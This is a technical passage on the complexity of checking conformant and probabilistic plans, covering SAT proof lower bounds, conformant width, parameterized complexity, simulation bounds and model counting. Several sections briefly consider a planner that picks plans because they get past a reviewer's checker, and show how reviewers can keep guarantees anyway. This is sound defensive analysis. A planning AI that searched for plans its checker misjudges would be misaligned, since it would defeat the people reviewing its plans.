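One can extract a resolution proof from a solver's run, so the run can't be much shorter than the shortest proof. Järvisalo and colleagues note that the best solvers can't solve some formulas with only a few hundred variables, though they handle others with millions. The classic example of a hard formula is the pigeonhole formula, which states that n + 1 pigeons each occupy one of n holes and that no two share a hole. This is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the impossibility has a length exponential in n.

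A plan can contain this problem without looking suspicious. Suppose a depot has 10 lockers and 11 parcels, and nobody knows where any parcel is. The model has 110 unknown facts, one for each parcel-locker pair. The only action is an audit, which turns on a warning lamp if some parcel is in no locker or two parcels share a locker. The goal is for the lamp to be on, and the plan is to run the audit once.

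The plan always works, because 11 parcels can't each have a locker to themselves. A person sees this immediately, but a checker based on resolution has to refute a pigeonhole formula with 110 variables and 561 clauses, and the work grows exponentially as the depot gets larger. As in the switch example, the difficulty is in the model's rules, but somebody might actually write these rules.

The lower bound applies to resolution, not to every possible checker. Pigeonhole formulas are symmetrical, since swapping two parcels or two lockers changes nothing. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) explains that symmetry still causes solvers to search regions equivalent to ones they have already ruled out. Adding clauses that leave only one case from each group of equivalent cases makes pigeonhole formulas easy. *Satsuma* (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2026) presents a program that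 adds such clauses and reports that it sped up the leading solver Kissat on competition formulas. The winner of the main track in 2026 combined Satsuma with Kissat.

This remedy works only when the problem has symmetry. If each parcel fits only certain lockers, in an irregular pattern, little symmetry may remain, and resolution proofs can still be exponentially long. A checker that can count would again solve the problem easily, since there are still more parcels than lockers.

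### Does proof complexity predict solving time?

A solver can't be fast if even the shortest proof is long, but it can still be slow when a short proof exists, because it has to find that proof. Järvisalo and colleagues therefore compared three measures of a proof: its length, its width (the number of literals in its largest clause) and its space (the number of clauses that must be in memory at once). They asked whether space predicts solving time when length and width don't.

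They built formulas from graphs in which truth spreads along arrows from the starting points to a final point, and added the contradictory claim that the final point is false. They replaced each variable with a small function of several new ones so that propagation alone could not find the contradiction. All the formulas have short, narrow proofs, but the space required for a proof varies from a constant to almost n, the number of variables. Combining 12 types of graph with eight functions gave 96 families of formulas. They ran two solvers, Minisat and Lingeling, for up to an hour per formula, with and without preprocessing, which simplifies the formula.

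| Type of graph | Space needed grows like | Time per variable, no preprocessing | Time per variable, with preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from butterfly networks | n / log² n | 63.8 ms | 0.94 ms |
| One large pyramid | √n | 56.9 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Row of growing pyramids | ⁴√n | 12.3 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Binary tree | log n | 1.2 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Chain of width 10 | constant | 6.0 ms | 0.58 ms |
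| Row of tiny pyramids | constant | 3.9 ms | 0.04 ms |

Without preprocessing, the formulas that needed the most space also took the longest to solve. The main exception is the binary trees, which the researchers attribute to their unusually large number of starting points, which translate into simple clauses. Based on length and width, all of these formulas should have taken similar times.

With preprocessing, most of the pattern disappeared. The large pyramids became about 500 times faster to solve, and faster than the chains, even though the chains need far less space. Preprocessing replaces the formula with a different one, whose space requirement is unknown. Reviewers would normally leave preprocessing on, so the measure fails in the setting that matters to them. Space is also impractical to compute for an arbitrary formula, so the researchers had to construct formulas specially.

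The same paper proves that if a formula with no solution has a backdoor of b variables for propagation, it has a proof that needs at most about b clauses in memory. For plan checking, this means that when actions have definite effects, the memory needed to prove a plan valid depends on the number of unknown starting facts, not on the length of the plan. The proof may still be exponentially long in b, as it is for the depot.

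### Where the formulas come from

More generally, SAT solvers succeed because they exploit the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances", according to Malik and Zhang, two of the developers of the influential solver Chaff. For example, nobody arranges a chip's circuits to confuse a solver, and developers tune their solvers on formulas from chip designs.

Formulas about plans resemble those used to check chips. Engineers often check a chip by making one copy of its circuit for each clock cycle, just as the plan checker makes one copy of the facts for each moment. Techniques that work on chip formulas should often work on plan formulas, and the planner timings suggest that they do. This is the best argument that SAT's success will extend to plan review.

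But if a planner selects plans because they get past the checker, as the pessimist fears, it is an adversarial source, and the competition results don't indicate how often the checker will fail.

People can deliberately build formulas that are hard for solvers. The 2026 QBF evaluation included families that Schleitzer and Beyersdorff constructed from results about proof systems. In one family, several solvers got no further than size 12 or 13, while others reached the maximum size of 70. Qute, which reached 70, came near the bottom of the normal-form track. In another family, about colouring graphs, the fastest run through just four sizes took more than 500 seconds. These results show that a solver's average score is a poor guide to how it will perform on inputs chosen with its weaknesses in mind. They don't show that a planner could create such inputs within a fixed model, because the formulas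 were built by specialists and needn't resemble any realistic plan.

### When SAT is not enough

Checking a conformant plan requires only SAT, but finding one is a different problem, as are some other questions that a reviewer might ask:

| Question | Logical form | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does this fixed plan work from every start? | for all | SAT |
| Is there a fixed plan that works from every start? | there exists, for all | QBF, or repeated SAT |
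| Does this plan, which specifies a reply to every move, beat any opponent? | for all | SAT |
| After this first step, can the planner recover from anything that happens? | for all, there exists | QBF |
| Does the plan hide a secret from someone watching? | for all, there exists | QBF |

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃∗∀∗ Hyperproperties*, connect the second question to research on computer security. A hyperproperty relates several runs of a system to one another. The existence of a conformant plan is a hyperproperty because it means there is a run such that every run with the same actions reaches the goal. They prove that one can translate planning problems into hyperproperty problems, and can translate hyperproperty problems into planning problems when the property has the form "there exist runs such that, for all other runs, …".

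Beutner and Finkbeiner's prototype translated planning problems within seconds, but existing verification tools couldn't solve even medium-sized ones. They explain that these tools explore every candidate for the first run, whereas planners use heuristics to search for a promising one. The tools therefore failed at finding plans rather than at checking them.

The last question in the table doesn't simplify in this way. Beutner and Finkbeiner give a standard definition of secrecy, in which every run must have a matching run with the same public inputs and outputs but a dummy value for the secret input. An observer then can't tell whether there was a real secret. To check this for a given plan with uncertain outcomes, the checker must find a match for every possible run, and the plan doesn't supply these matches.

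Checking a plan against an opponent doesn't always require QBF. If the plan includes a rule that determines the planner's reply to every move, the opponent's moves can be treated like any other unknown facts, and for a game of limited length a SAT solver can look for a sequence of moves that defeats the rule. Quantifiers alternate when the plan leaves its own later choices open, because each further round of move and reply can then add another "for all" and "there exists".

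Some formulas in the 2026 QBF evaluation are of this open-ended kind. One family concerns whether a player can get the full score within a given number of steps, whatever the other players do. Of the 152 formulas submitted, 37 remained unsolved when the organisers tested them. A reviewer can avoid such problems by requiring the planner to state in advance a rule for its replies that is quick to apply. The planner then has to find the replies, and the reviewer only has to look for a case in which they fail.

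## Which planning problems guarantee that every plan can be checked quickly?

Unlike a SAT solver's past results, some domain models guarantee that every plan can be checked quickly, because a small set of starting states is enough to test any plan for them. Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, identify many such models by a number called conformant width. They aim to turn conformant planning into classical planning, but their theorems are just as useful to a reviewer who already has a plan.

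### Twenty tests instead of a million

In one of Palacios and Geffner's examples, at least one of n facts x₁, …, xₙ is true, and nobody knows which. There are n actions, and action aᵢ achieves the goal if xᵢ is true. For example, a ship might have 20 emergency radios, at least one of which works. The goal is to send a distress call, and each action tries one radio.

Any combination of working and broken radios is possible except "all broken", so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible starting states. The 20 states in which exactly one radio works form a basis, so a reviewer needs to check a plan only from those. If a plan never tries radio 7, for example, it fails from the state in which only radio 7 works. A plan that succeeds from all 20 states must therefore try every radio, and it also succeeds from every other state because additional working radios do no harm.

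### How to calculate the width

The definition starts with relevance, which captures how uncertainty about one literal can spread to another:

1. Every literal is relevant to itself.
2. L is relevant to L′ if L is a condition of a rule that makes L′ true. (A rule that makes a fact false makes its negation true.)
3. L is relevant to L′ if L is relevant to some L″ that is relevant to L′.
4. L is relevant to L′ if "not L" is relevant to "not L′".

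The fourth part covers literals that protect something. For example, if a flat battery would cut off a call, a charged battery is relevant to keeping the call going.

An action's preconditions don't count as relevant to its effects. A conformant plan may use an action only if its preconditions hold whatever the starting state, so they don't make its effects uncertain. The reviewer must still check each precondition, just as they check each goal.

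The model describes the start as a list of clauses, and a clause with one literal states a known fact. The uncertainty about the start consists of the longer clauses, together with "x, or not x" for every unknown fact x. Each of these clauses is relevant to L only if all its literals are, so "x, or not x" counts only if x and its negation can both help to bring about L. A broken radio never helps to send a call, so the only relevant clause in the radio example is "x₁, or x₂, …, or x₂₀".

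The cover of a set of clauses is a list of cases. Each case is a minimal set of literals that is consistent with the description of the start and includes a literal from every clause in the set. Every possible starting state fits at least one case. A case settles a clause if the case and the description of the start together imply one of the clause's literals.

The width of L is the smallest number of clauses whose cover settles every clause relevant to L. We can choose them from the relevant clauses and from clauses of the form "x or not x", where x is any fact that appears in a relevant clause. The width of the model is the largest width of any goal or precondition. Width can't exceed the number of unknown facts.

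In the radio example, the single relevant clause has 20 cases, one per radio, and each settles the clause, so the width is 1. The robot on the 5×5 grid also has width 1. Its starting row is irrelevant to the goal of ending in column 3, and the clause "column 1, or column 2, …, or column 5" yields five cases, each of which fixes the starting column.

The three switches have width 3, the maximum, because each switch can help in either position. The depot with 11 parcels and 10 lockers has width 110 for the same reason, since either a parcel's presence in a locker or its absence can turn on the warning lamp.

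Grastien and Scala use a simpler measure, which counts the uncertain variables that affect a goal or precondition. It also gives the grid a width of 1, treating the column as one variable with five values, but it would give the radios a width of 20. They show that a small change can raise the width: if the grid contains a swamp that the robot can't leave, with a wall beside it, the width becomes 2 because the row and the column both affect whether the robot gets stuck.

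### Why low width gives a small basis

The proof generalises the observation that extra working radios do no harm. Suppose every literal relevant to L that is true in a starting state s′ is also true in a starting state s. Then any plan that can run from both states and achieves L from s′ also achieves L from s.

One can prove this by induction on the length of the plan. With no actions, L must already be true in s′, and it is then true in s because L is relevant to itself. For a longer plan, consider the last action in the run from s′:

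- **A rule made L true.** All the rule's conditions are relevant to L. By the result for shorter plans, they also hold in the run from s, so the rule fires there too.
- **L was already true and stayed true.** Every rule that could have undone L had a condition that was false. The falsity of that condition is relevant to L, by the fourth part of the definition. The condition is therefore false in the run from s as well, and L stays true there.

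A basis can be built by choosing one starting state for each case in the cover of each goal and precondition L. In that state, the only true literals relevant to L are those that the case implies. Any starting state s fits some case, so everything that case implies is true in s. Every literal relevant to L that is true in the state chosen for that case is therefore also true in s. If the plan achieves L from the chosen state, it also achieves L from s.

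A case takes one literal from each of w clauses. If no clause has more than d literals, there are at most dʷ cases. With q goals and preconditions, the basis has at most q·dʷ states, which is polynomial for any fixed width w. For the radios, the bound is 1 × 20¹ = 20.

For the grid, the bound is 2 × 5 = 10, but one state can cover both a row and a column, so the five squares on a diagonal are enough. A 100×100 grid would need 100 simulations instead of 10,000. The construction doesn't always find the smallest basis, since two opposite corners are enough for an empty grid of any size.

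The proof assumes that every action has a definite effect and that the description of the start is in prime implicate form, meaning it lists every clause that follows from it, except tautologies and clauses that a shorter listed clause already implies. This form ensures that a suitable state exists for each case. Suppose instead that every possible start contained some relevant true literal that the case did not imply. Then the clause "at least one of these literals is true" would follow from the description. That clause would contain a relevant clause, which the case must settle by implying one of its literals, but we supposed that the case implies none of them.

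Most benchmark models are already in this form or are easy to convert, because they describe the start with separate "exactly one of these" statements. Conversion took at most 48 seconds on the benchmarks that Palacios and Geffner's planner solved. But it can fail. Rao's keys, a domain in a 2008 competition, included problems with over 300 clauses about the start. These clauses produced more than 5,000 prime implicates, and the program ran out of memory.

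### Checking every case in one pass

A reviewer can also follow all the cases at once. For each literal L and case t, Palacios and Geffner introduce a fact, KL/t, which means that L is certain to hold now if t held at the start. Once KL/t is true for every case t in a cover, L is certain to hold.

They illustrate this with an object that starts at place A or B and must end up at C. Trying to pick up the object where it isn't has no effect, but trying to pick up with a full hand puts the held object down.

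| Action | If the object began at A | If the object began at B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up at A | in hand | at B |
| Drop at C | at C | at B |
| Pick up at B | at C | in hand |
| Drop at C | at C | at C |

Both columns end at C, so the plan works. Without the first drop, it would fail for an object that began at A, because the robot would arrive at B with a full hand and leave the object there.

The translation Kᵢ does this for cases drawn from at most i clauses, and its size is polynomial for a fixed i. As a checker, it is sound for every model with definite effects and complete if the model's width is at most i. K₀, which uses no cases, amounts to tracking each fact as true, false or unknown. K₁ is enough for the radios and the grid. The five-rule version of the switch plan needs K₃, which is the same as trying all eight starting states.

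A polynomial translation can still be large. For a 96×96 grid, K₁ turned 196 facts and 760 rules into 37,248 facts and 75,054 rules.

### When the planner chooses the plan

A basis depends on the model, not on the plan. Even if a planner searches for the most confusing plan it can find, the reviewer needs only the same simulations, each taking time proportional to the plan's length. The pessimist's argument therefore fails for models of low width, though it is still a reason not to rely on a solver's track record.

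Before seeing any plan, the reviewer can also check whether the guarantee applies, because testing whether a model has width at most i takes polynomial time for any fixed i. Palacios and Geffner define width by counting clauses partly because verifying that an arbitrary list of cases leaves nothing out is coNP-hard.

The guarantee has limits. If the planner also writes the model, it can write one of high width, although the reviewer could measure its width. A basis also shows only whether a plan always works, not the probability of success for a plan that sometimes fails.

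Actions with uncertain outcomes are harder to handle. Palacios and Geffner treat each outcome as determined by a hidden fact fixed at the start, which is correct only if each such action occurs once. Suppose an action moves a robot either up or right, starting from the bottom-left corner. With one hidden fact, repeating the action always sends the robot to the top-left or bottom-right corner, but the real robot could mix the two moves. Each repetition therefore needs its own hidden fact, as in the SAT check, so the amount of uncertainty depends on how often the plan uses these actions.

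### The width of benchmark problems

Palacios and Geffner calculated the width of 15 benchmark domains, in which n and m set the size of the problem:

| Domain | Unknown facts | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (n combinations) | n | 1 |
| UTS (n locations) | n | 1 |
| Ring (n rooms) | 4n | 1 |
| Bomb in the toilet (n bombs) | n | 1 |
| Comm (n signals) | n | 1 |
| Square-centre (n×n grid) | 2n | 1 |
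| Cube-centre (n×n×n cube) | 3n | 1 |
| Grid (keys of unknown shape) | n·m | 1 |
| Logistics (n packages, m locations) | n·m | 1 |
| Coins (n coins, m locations) | n·m | 1 |
| Look-and-grab (m objects, n×n grid) | n²·m | m |
| 1-dispose (m objects, n×n grid) | n²·m | m |
| Blocks (n blocks) | n(n−1) + 3n + 1 | the same |
| Sorting networks (n bits) | n | n |
| Adders (n pairs of bits) | 2n | 2n |

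In the ten domains of width 1, larger problems have more unknown facts, but each goal still depends on only one piece of uncertainty. In the logistics domain, for example, one package's starting location doesn't affect the delivery of another.

In look-and-grab and 1-dispose, the robot's hand holds a limited load and must be empty before it can pick anything up. Whether the hand is empty depends on where all the objects started, so the width grows with the number of objects. In 1-dispose with two objects on an 8×8 grid, each object has 64 possible positions. The cover then has 64² = 4,096 cases, as many as there are starting states, so the theorem does not reduce the number of cases to check.

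In the last three domains, all the unknown facts interact. With ten blocks, the width is 121. High width removes this particular guarantee, but it doesn't make a check slow. One of the competition problems about blocks has maximal width but only 231 possible starting states, so a reviewer could try them all.

### Does low width come from the world or from the modeller?

Real projects resemble the first ten domains when their parts are independent. A company that ships 50 packages can usually check each delivery separately. Engineers also have good reason to keep subsystems independent, because faults are then easier to find.

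But high width also occurs outside contrived puzzles. Real projects share vehicles, staff and money, which can link uncertainties as the robot's hand does. Adders are a standard part of computer chips, and a 64-bit adder has a width of 128.

People wrote the benchmarks to compare planners, so the benchmarks are weak evidence of how common each kind of planning problem is. Palacios and Geffner note that "few practical problems are purely conformant". In most real projects, people look at what has happened and adjust.

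Something similar is true of classical planning. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) note in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal but some are more Equal* that finding plans is PSPACE-complete even in a very simple planning language, yet most benchmarks written in such languages are NP-complete or easier. They explain that a language may be able to express very hard problems that are not natural to write in it. If the same is true of planning with an uncertain starting state, people will mostly write models that are easier than the worst case, regardless of what the real problems are like.

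The same problem can have a different width depending on how a modeller writes it down. Suppose ten jobs must all finish before a deadline, and each takes either one hour or two. One modeller uses facts of the form "it is exactly k o'clock". A slow job can lead to one clock time and a fast job to another, so both possibilities are relevant to the goal. The width is 10, and a reviewer following the theorem would try all 1,024 combinations. Another modeller uses facts of the form "at least k hours remain". Now only a fast job can help, so no uncertain clause is relevant and the width is 0. The basis is a single state in which every job is slow.

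Palacios and Geffner found a related effect in the sorting-network domain when they replaced facts about single entries with facts comparing pairs of entries. The width remained maximal, but even K₀ could now find plans for up to 20 entries. They define the effective width as the smallest i for which Kᵢ yields a plan.

Low width thus partly reflects the modeller's habits. A reviewer who is confident that the model is accurate can still rely on the guarantee, because it holds whatever the reason for the low width. But the reviewer can't tell from the benchmark table whether a new model will have low width, and would need to calculate that model's width to find out.

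### Other ways to measure structure

Width is a parameter, a number that describes some aspect of a problem other than its total size. A problem is **fixed-parameter tractable** if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, k is the parameter and c is a constant. The function f may grow very quickly, but it doesn't depend on n. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2ᵏ·n steps is about a million, while nᵏ steps is 10³⁰.

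Checking a conformant plan is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unknown facts, k, because 2ᵏ simulations are enough, one for each possible start. *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Reductions to SAT for Planning* (De Haan, Kronegger and Pfandler, 2015) applies this idea to finding plans of polynomial length. It gives a SAT solver one copy of the problem for each possible start and requires all the copies to use the same actions. When few facts are unknown, two SAT calls can also determine whether a given action is essential, meaning that some plan works with it and none works without it. A reviewer could use this test to check whether a risky step can be avoided.

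The bound for conformant width is weaker because it contains the term dʷ, where w is the width and d is the length of the longest clause, which can grow with the model. If every clause has 64 literals, the bound allows 4,096 cases per goal at width 2 and about a billion at width 5.

Researchers have mostly studied parameters for finding plans from a known start. In *The Complexity of Planning Revisited*, Bäckström, Chen and colleagues (2012) use plan length as the parameter and prove that finding a plan of at most k steps is complete for W[2], so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. If each action can change only one variable, the problem is complete for W[1], so it is probably easier but still probably not fixed-parameter tractable. If no two actions set the same variable to the same value, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

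A related result may help explain why planners do well in practice. A standard planning algorithm runs in fixed-parameter time if each action has few preconditions and few actions share an effect, as in many versions of the logistics domain. Fixed-parameter tractability doesn't guarantee speed, though. The bound that Bäckström and colleagues prove for their tractable case allows about 3 × 10⁴⁵ search steps for a plan of five actions.

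*A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues, 2013) shows that, under standard assumptions, preprocessing can always shrink a tractable problem to a size polynomial in k only in two very restricted cases. *Parameterized Complexity of Optimal Planning* (Kronegger, Pfandler and Pichler) classifies every combination of nine parameters in six settings, and some of the combinations do not help at all.

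Other papers study the causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changes in the second can depend on the first. *Planning over Chain Causal Graphs for Variables with Domains of Size 5* (2014) proves that finding plans is NP-hard even if the graph is a chain, which has treewidth 1, and each variable has only five values. It also cites a theorem by Chen and Giménez that restricting the graph's structure alone makes planning tractable only if the restriction limits the size of the largest connected component. *A Refined View of Causal Graphs and Component Sizes* (2014) shows that limiting both path length and the number of arrows at each point limits the size of the components.

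Giménez and Jonsson (2011) prove in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* that finding plans is NP-complete for some tree-like causal graphs, even if every variable has just two values. They also describe a class of problems that a planner can solve quickly although the shortest plan is exponentially long. The planner writes the plan compactly using macros, which are named sequences of actions. A reviewer who simulated such a plan one action at a time would need exponential time, even if the initial state were known.

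Since these results are about finding plans, they don't carry over directly to checking them. The last column of the next table is a derivation from the DNF translation and from the theory of width:

| Parameter | Finding a plan | Checking a conformant plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan length | W[2]-complete, even from a known start | coNP-complete even at length 1 |
| Treewidth of the causal graph | NP-hard even at treewidth 1, from a known start | coNP-complete even at treewidth 1 |
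| Largest component of the causal graph | polynomial if bounded, from a known start | width is at most the number of unknown facts in a component |
| Number of unknown facts, k | reducible to SAT in fixed-parameter time, for plans of polynomial length | at most 2ᵏ simulations |
| Conformant width, w | polynomial translation to classical planning for each fixed w | basis of polynomial size for each fixed w |

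The entries for length and treewidth both follow from the switch plan. That plan has only one action, and its causal graph is a star with an arrow from each switch to the goal. A star has treewidth 1, however many switches there are. A plan can therefore still be hard to check when it is short and its model is tree-like.

### The width of a single plan

Palacios and Geffner define width for a whole model, but a plan may use only a few of the model's actions. Their proof also supports a version of width for a single plan, which is derived below.

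A literal is plan-relevant to L if it is relevant to L under only the rules of actions in the plan. The induction above uses only these rules, so it still works with this narrower relation. The reviewer needs to consider only the goals and the preconditions of the plan's actions. The plan's width for L is the smallest number of clauses whose cover settles every clause that is plan-relevant to L.

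The reviewer should still choose the clauses for the cover from those available for the whole model, because a plan's width for L is then never greater than the model's. Suppose an object is in exactly one of ten rooms, and a plan's success depends on whether it is in room 1 and whether it is in room 2. The clause "room 1, or room 2, …, or room 10" settles both questions, so the width is 1. That clause isn't plan-relevant, because it mentions eight rooms that are irrelevant to the plan. If the reviewer could use only plan-relevant clauses, they would need both "room 1, or not room 1" and "room 2, or not room 2", and the width would rise to 2.

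In the radio example, a plan that tries all 20 radios has width 1 and needs 20 simulations. A plan that omits radio 7 has width 0, because the only uncertain clause includes a radio that the plan never uses. The reviewer needs to simulate only one starting state, in which radio 7 works and the other 19 are broken, and the plan fails from it.

A model of high width can therefore have many plans of low width. If a factory has 100 unknown facts but a repair plan's actions involve only three of them, the plan's width is at most 3. The reviewer can calculate the plan's width as soon as the plan arrives, but unlike the model's width, it gives no guarantee in advance, because the planner chooses which actions to use. For the switch plan, the two widths are equal, because the plan uses the model's only action.

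## Is estimating a plan's chance of success as hard in practice as in theory?

A small basis shows whether a plan always works, but many acceptable plans sometimes fail, and for these a reviewer needs the probability of success. Deciding whether that probability reaches a threshold is PP-complete, but it is often easier in practice than this worst-case result suggests, because a reviewer can simulate the plan many times and count the successes.

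### Close calls

The hardness proof by Goldsmith and colleagues sets the threshold at exactly one half. With 60 unknown facts, there are 2⁶⁰ equally likely starting states. A correct checker must accept a plan that works from exactly half of them and reject a plan that works from one fewer. The two plans' chances of success differ by about 10⁻¹⁸.

The theorem depends on tiny differences between a plan's chance of success and the threshold. A checker that could always detect these differences, at any threshold, could also find the exact probability, whereas simulation gives only the first few digits.

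### How many runs are enough

To simulate a plan, the reviewer draws a starting state according to the model's probabilities, draws an outcome for each uncertain action, and records whether the plan reaches the goal. If p is the true probability of success and p̂ is the fraction of N independent runs that succeed, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

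For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, N must be at least ln(200) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500. The formula doesn't include the number of possible states, so a model with 20,000 unknown facts needs no more runs than one with 20, although each run takes longer. At a millisecond per run, the test takes less than half a minute.

Extra confidence is cheap, since 99.9% takes only 38,000 runs. Extra accuracy is expensive, because an error limit ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. The sand-castle plan "dig, dig, build", which succeeds with probability 0.4375, shows how the cost rises near the threshold:

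| Threshold | Distance from 0.4375 | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0375 | 1,900 |
| 0.43 | 0.0075 | 47,000 |
| 0.437 | 0.0005 | 10.6 million |
| 0.4374 | 0.0001 | 265 million |
| 0.4375 | 0 | no number is enough |

A reviewer can usually accept this. The probabilities in a model are estimates, and few are accurate to 0.0001, so a plan whose chance of success is within 0.0001 of the threshold is borderline even if that chance is calculated exactly.

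Hoeffding's bound also holds for any plan, however the planner chose it, as long as the reviewer draws the runs after receiving the plan. If the planner can resubmit until something passes, the reviewer needs more runs, but not many more. With 95,600 runs per plan, the reviewer can be 99% confident that none of a million estimates is off by 0.01 or more. Even a fixed sample that the planner has seen can work. If there are ten actions, all deterministic, there are 10⁵⁰ plans of 50 steps, and about 602,000 random starting states are enough to estimate all of them at once to within 0.01 with the same confidence. A planner that searches for plans the checker gets wrong therefore gains almost nothing, since it can expect to find only errors smaller than 0.01.

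### Rare failures

Those small errors matter when a failure would be a disaster. Suppose the reviewer wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. A plan with failure rate r has probability (1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−rN) of completing N runs without a failure. For r = 10⁻⁶, this probability falls to 5% at about three million runs, so that many runs without a failure rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

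This test also rejects many good plans. A plan that fails once in two million runs meets the standard, but it has only a 22% chance of finishing the test without a failure. The reviewer could instead run the plan 4.7 million times and allow one failure, which gives the same assurance.

At a millisecond per run, three million runs take 50 minutes. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion would take 35 days on one processor. Physical trials usually can't meet either standard. Random runs can't show that a plan never fails unless they cover every case, and a plan with a single failing start among 2⁶⁰ would almost certainly pass all these tests.

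### Failures with no fixed probability

Suppose a plan for sorting parcels fails only when two parcels with the same label arrive together. With ordinary customers, this happens once in ten million deliveries, and simulation can confirm that rate. But a customer who discovers the flaw could send such a pair every morning, and the simulated rate would not predict how often the plan fails then.

Unusual conditions cause a milder version of the problem. During a flood, states that were rare in the model may become common. A reviewer who is confident that no starting state becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as the model assumes can conclude that the failure rate rises at most 1,000-fold, from one in a million to one in a thousand. This limit doesn't apply when an opponent can choose the starting state. The reviewer then has to check whether the plan works from every state the opponent can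 bring about, which is the conformant question again and calls for a SAT solver.

The same difficulty can arise when a plan leaves the order of some steps open, a case Goldsmith and colleagues also consider. If the order is random, evaluating the plan is still PP-complete, and a simulation can draw the order along with the other random events. If the plan must be good enough in its worst possible order, the problem moves to a class above PP, and an average over random orders may be a poor guide to the worst one.

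### Aiming the simulation at failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a cooling plan fails if pumps 1, 2 and 3 are all broken, and each pump is independently broken with probability 0.01. The failure rate is one in a million. If the reviewer simulates each of these pumps as broken half the time, one run in eight fails. Each failed run counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 of a failure, which brings the average back to one in a million. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is usually within about 5% of the true rate.

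The reviewer had to know which pumps mattered. If the plan also fails when pumps 4, 5 and 6 are all broken, the true failure rate is about two in a million, but 10,000 runs have only a 1% chance of including this second failure. The reviewer would probably get an estimate that looks precise but is half the true value.

For the one-step plans built from DNF formulas, the rules identify the starting states that lead to success. A program can pick a rule with probability proportional to the number of starting states in which it fires, pick one of those states at random, and count the draw only if no earlier rule fires there. In the four-rule switch plan, each rule fires in two states, which makes eight rule-state pairs. State 111 appears twice, so on average seven-eighths of the draws count, and 8 × 7/8 gives the seven working states. This method stays accurate even when success is extremely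 rare. *Model Counting* (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026), a report on a research meeting, includes counting for DNF formulas among the standard problems for approximate methods.

No comparable list exists for the failures. A fast method that always estimated the failure rate to within a factor of two would distinguish a rate of zero from any other rate. It would therefore also identify conformant plans, which never fail, and identifying them is coNP-complete.

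### Counting failures with a SAT solver

When nobody knows which starting states lead to failure, a SAT solver can search for them. Suppose about a million of 2⁶⁰ equally likely starting states lead to failure, a rate of roughly one in a trillion. The reviewer adds random conditions to the failure formula, such as "an even number of these facts are true". Each condition removes about half of the remaining failing states, so about 64 are left after 14 conditions. The solver lists these, and the reviewer multiplies their number by 2¹⁴ to estimate the total.

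According to Marquis and colleagues, this approach produced the first practical approximate counters with rigorous guarantees. It needs only polynomially many solver calls, so if each call is fast, the reviewer can estimate even a tiny failure rate to within a chosen percentage of its true value. Each call can still be slow, but the difficulty is then that of SAT rather than PP.

*CSB* (2026) tests a counter of this kind on 661 formulas about bit-vectors, the fixed-length strings of bits in which computers store numbers. It counted the solutions to 640 formulas in approximate mode and 418 in exact mode. The previous best approximate counter did so for 111. However, Marquis and colleagues note that recent exact counters often outperform approximate ones.

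### Exact counting

Many exact counters translate a formula into a circuit in which counting is easy, usually one in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF). Such a circuit combines literals using "and" and "or". The parts of an "and" can't share variables, so their probabilities multiply if the facts are independent. The parts of an "or" can't be true together, so their probabilities add.

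The four-rule switch plan works in exactly the cases that this formula describes:

x₁, or (not x₁, and (x₃, or (not x₃, and not x₂)))

If every switch is equally likely to be on or off, the probability is 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 0.875. If each switch is on with probability 0.9, the same circuit gives 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.991. A reviewer who has the circuit can therefore try new probabilities with very little computation. Building the circuit is the hard part, because some formulas have only exponentially large circuits.

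A counter builds the circuit by trying both values of a variable, splitting what remains into parts that share no variables, and storing each part's count for reuse. It learns clauses from conflicts, as a SAT solver does, but it can't stop at the first solution. Counting is #P-complete even when every clause has two literals, although finding a solution is easy in that case.

Developers have compared their model counters in an annual Model Counting Competition since 2020. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) describes four tracks. Two types of counting in these tracks suit plans well. Weighted counting allows for unequal probabilities, and projected counting considers only selected variables, such as the facts at the start. In *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, Soos and Meel (2025) ran their program Ganak2 on 1,600 formulas from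 past competitions. With a limit of one hour per formula, it counted 1,121 (70%), while the previous best approach counted 1,032.

A wrong count is harder to notice than a wrong counterexample, which one simulation would expose. According to Marquis and colleagues, bugs are still quite common in counters. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Markus Hecher reviewed the competition from 2020 to 2025 and noted that entrants still had no shared framework for basic testing. The organisers' proposals for 2026 included having counters produce certificates.

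Such a certificate contains the circuit and a proof that it is equivalent to the formula. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) used certificates and the proof assistant Lean to prove the counts for 96 of 180 formulas from the 2022 competition. The largest certificate was 33.9 gigabytes. They also found that an existing checker, which nobody had proved correct, reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates because of a bug that a one-line change fixed. A reviewer without a certificate can at least compare the count with a simulation, since 26,500 runs would expose almost any error much larger than 0.01.

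### A robot on a 3×3 grid

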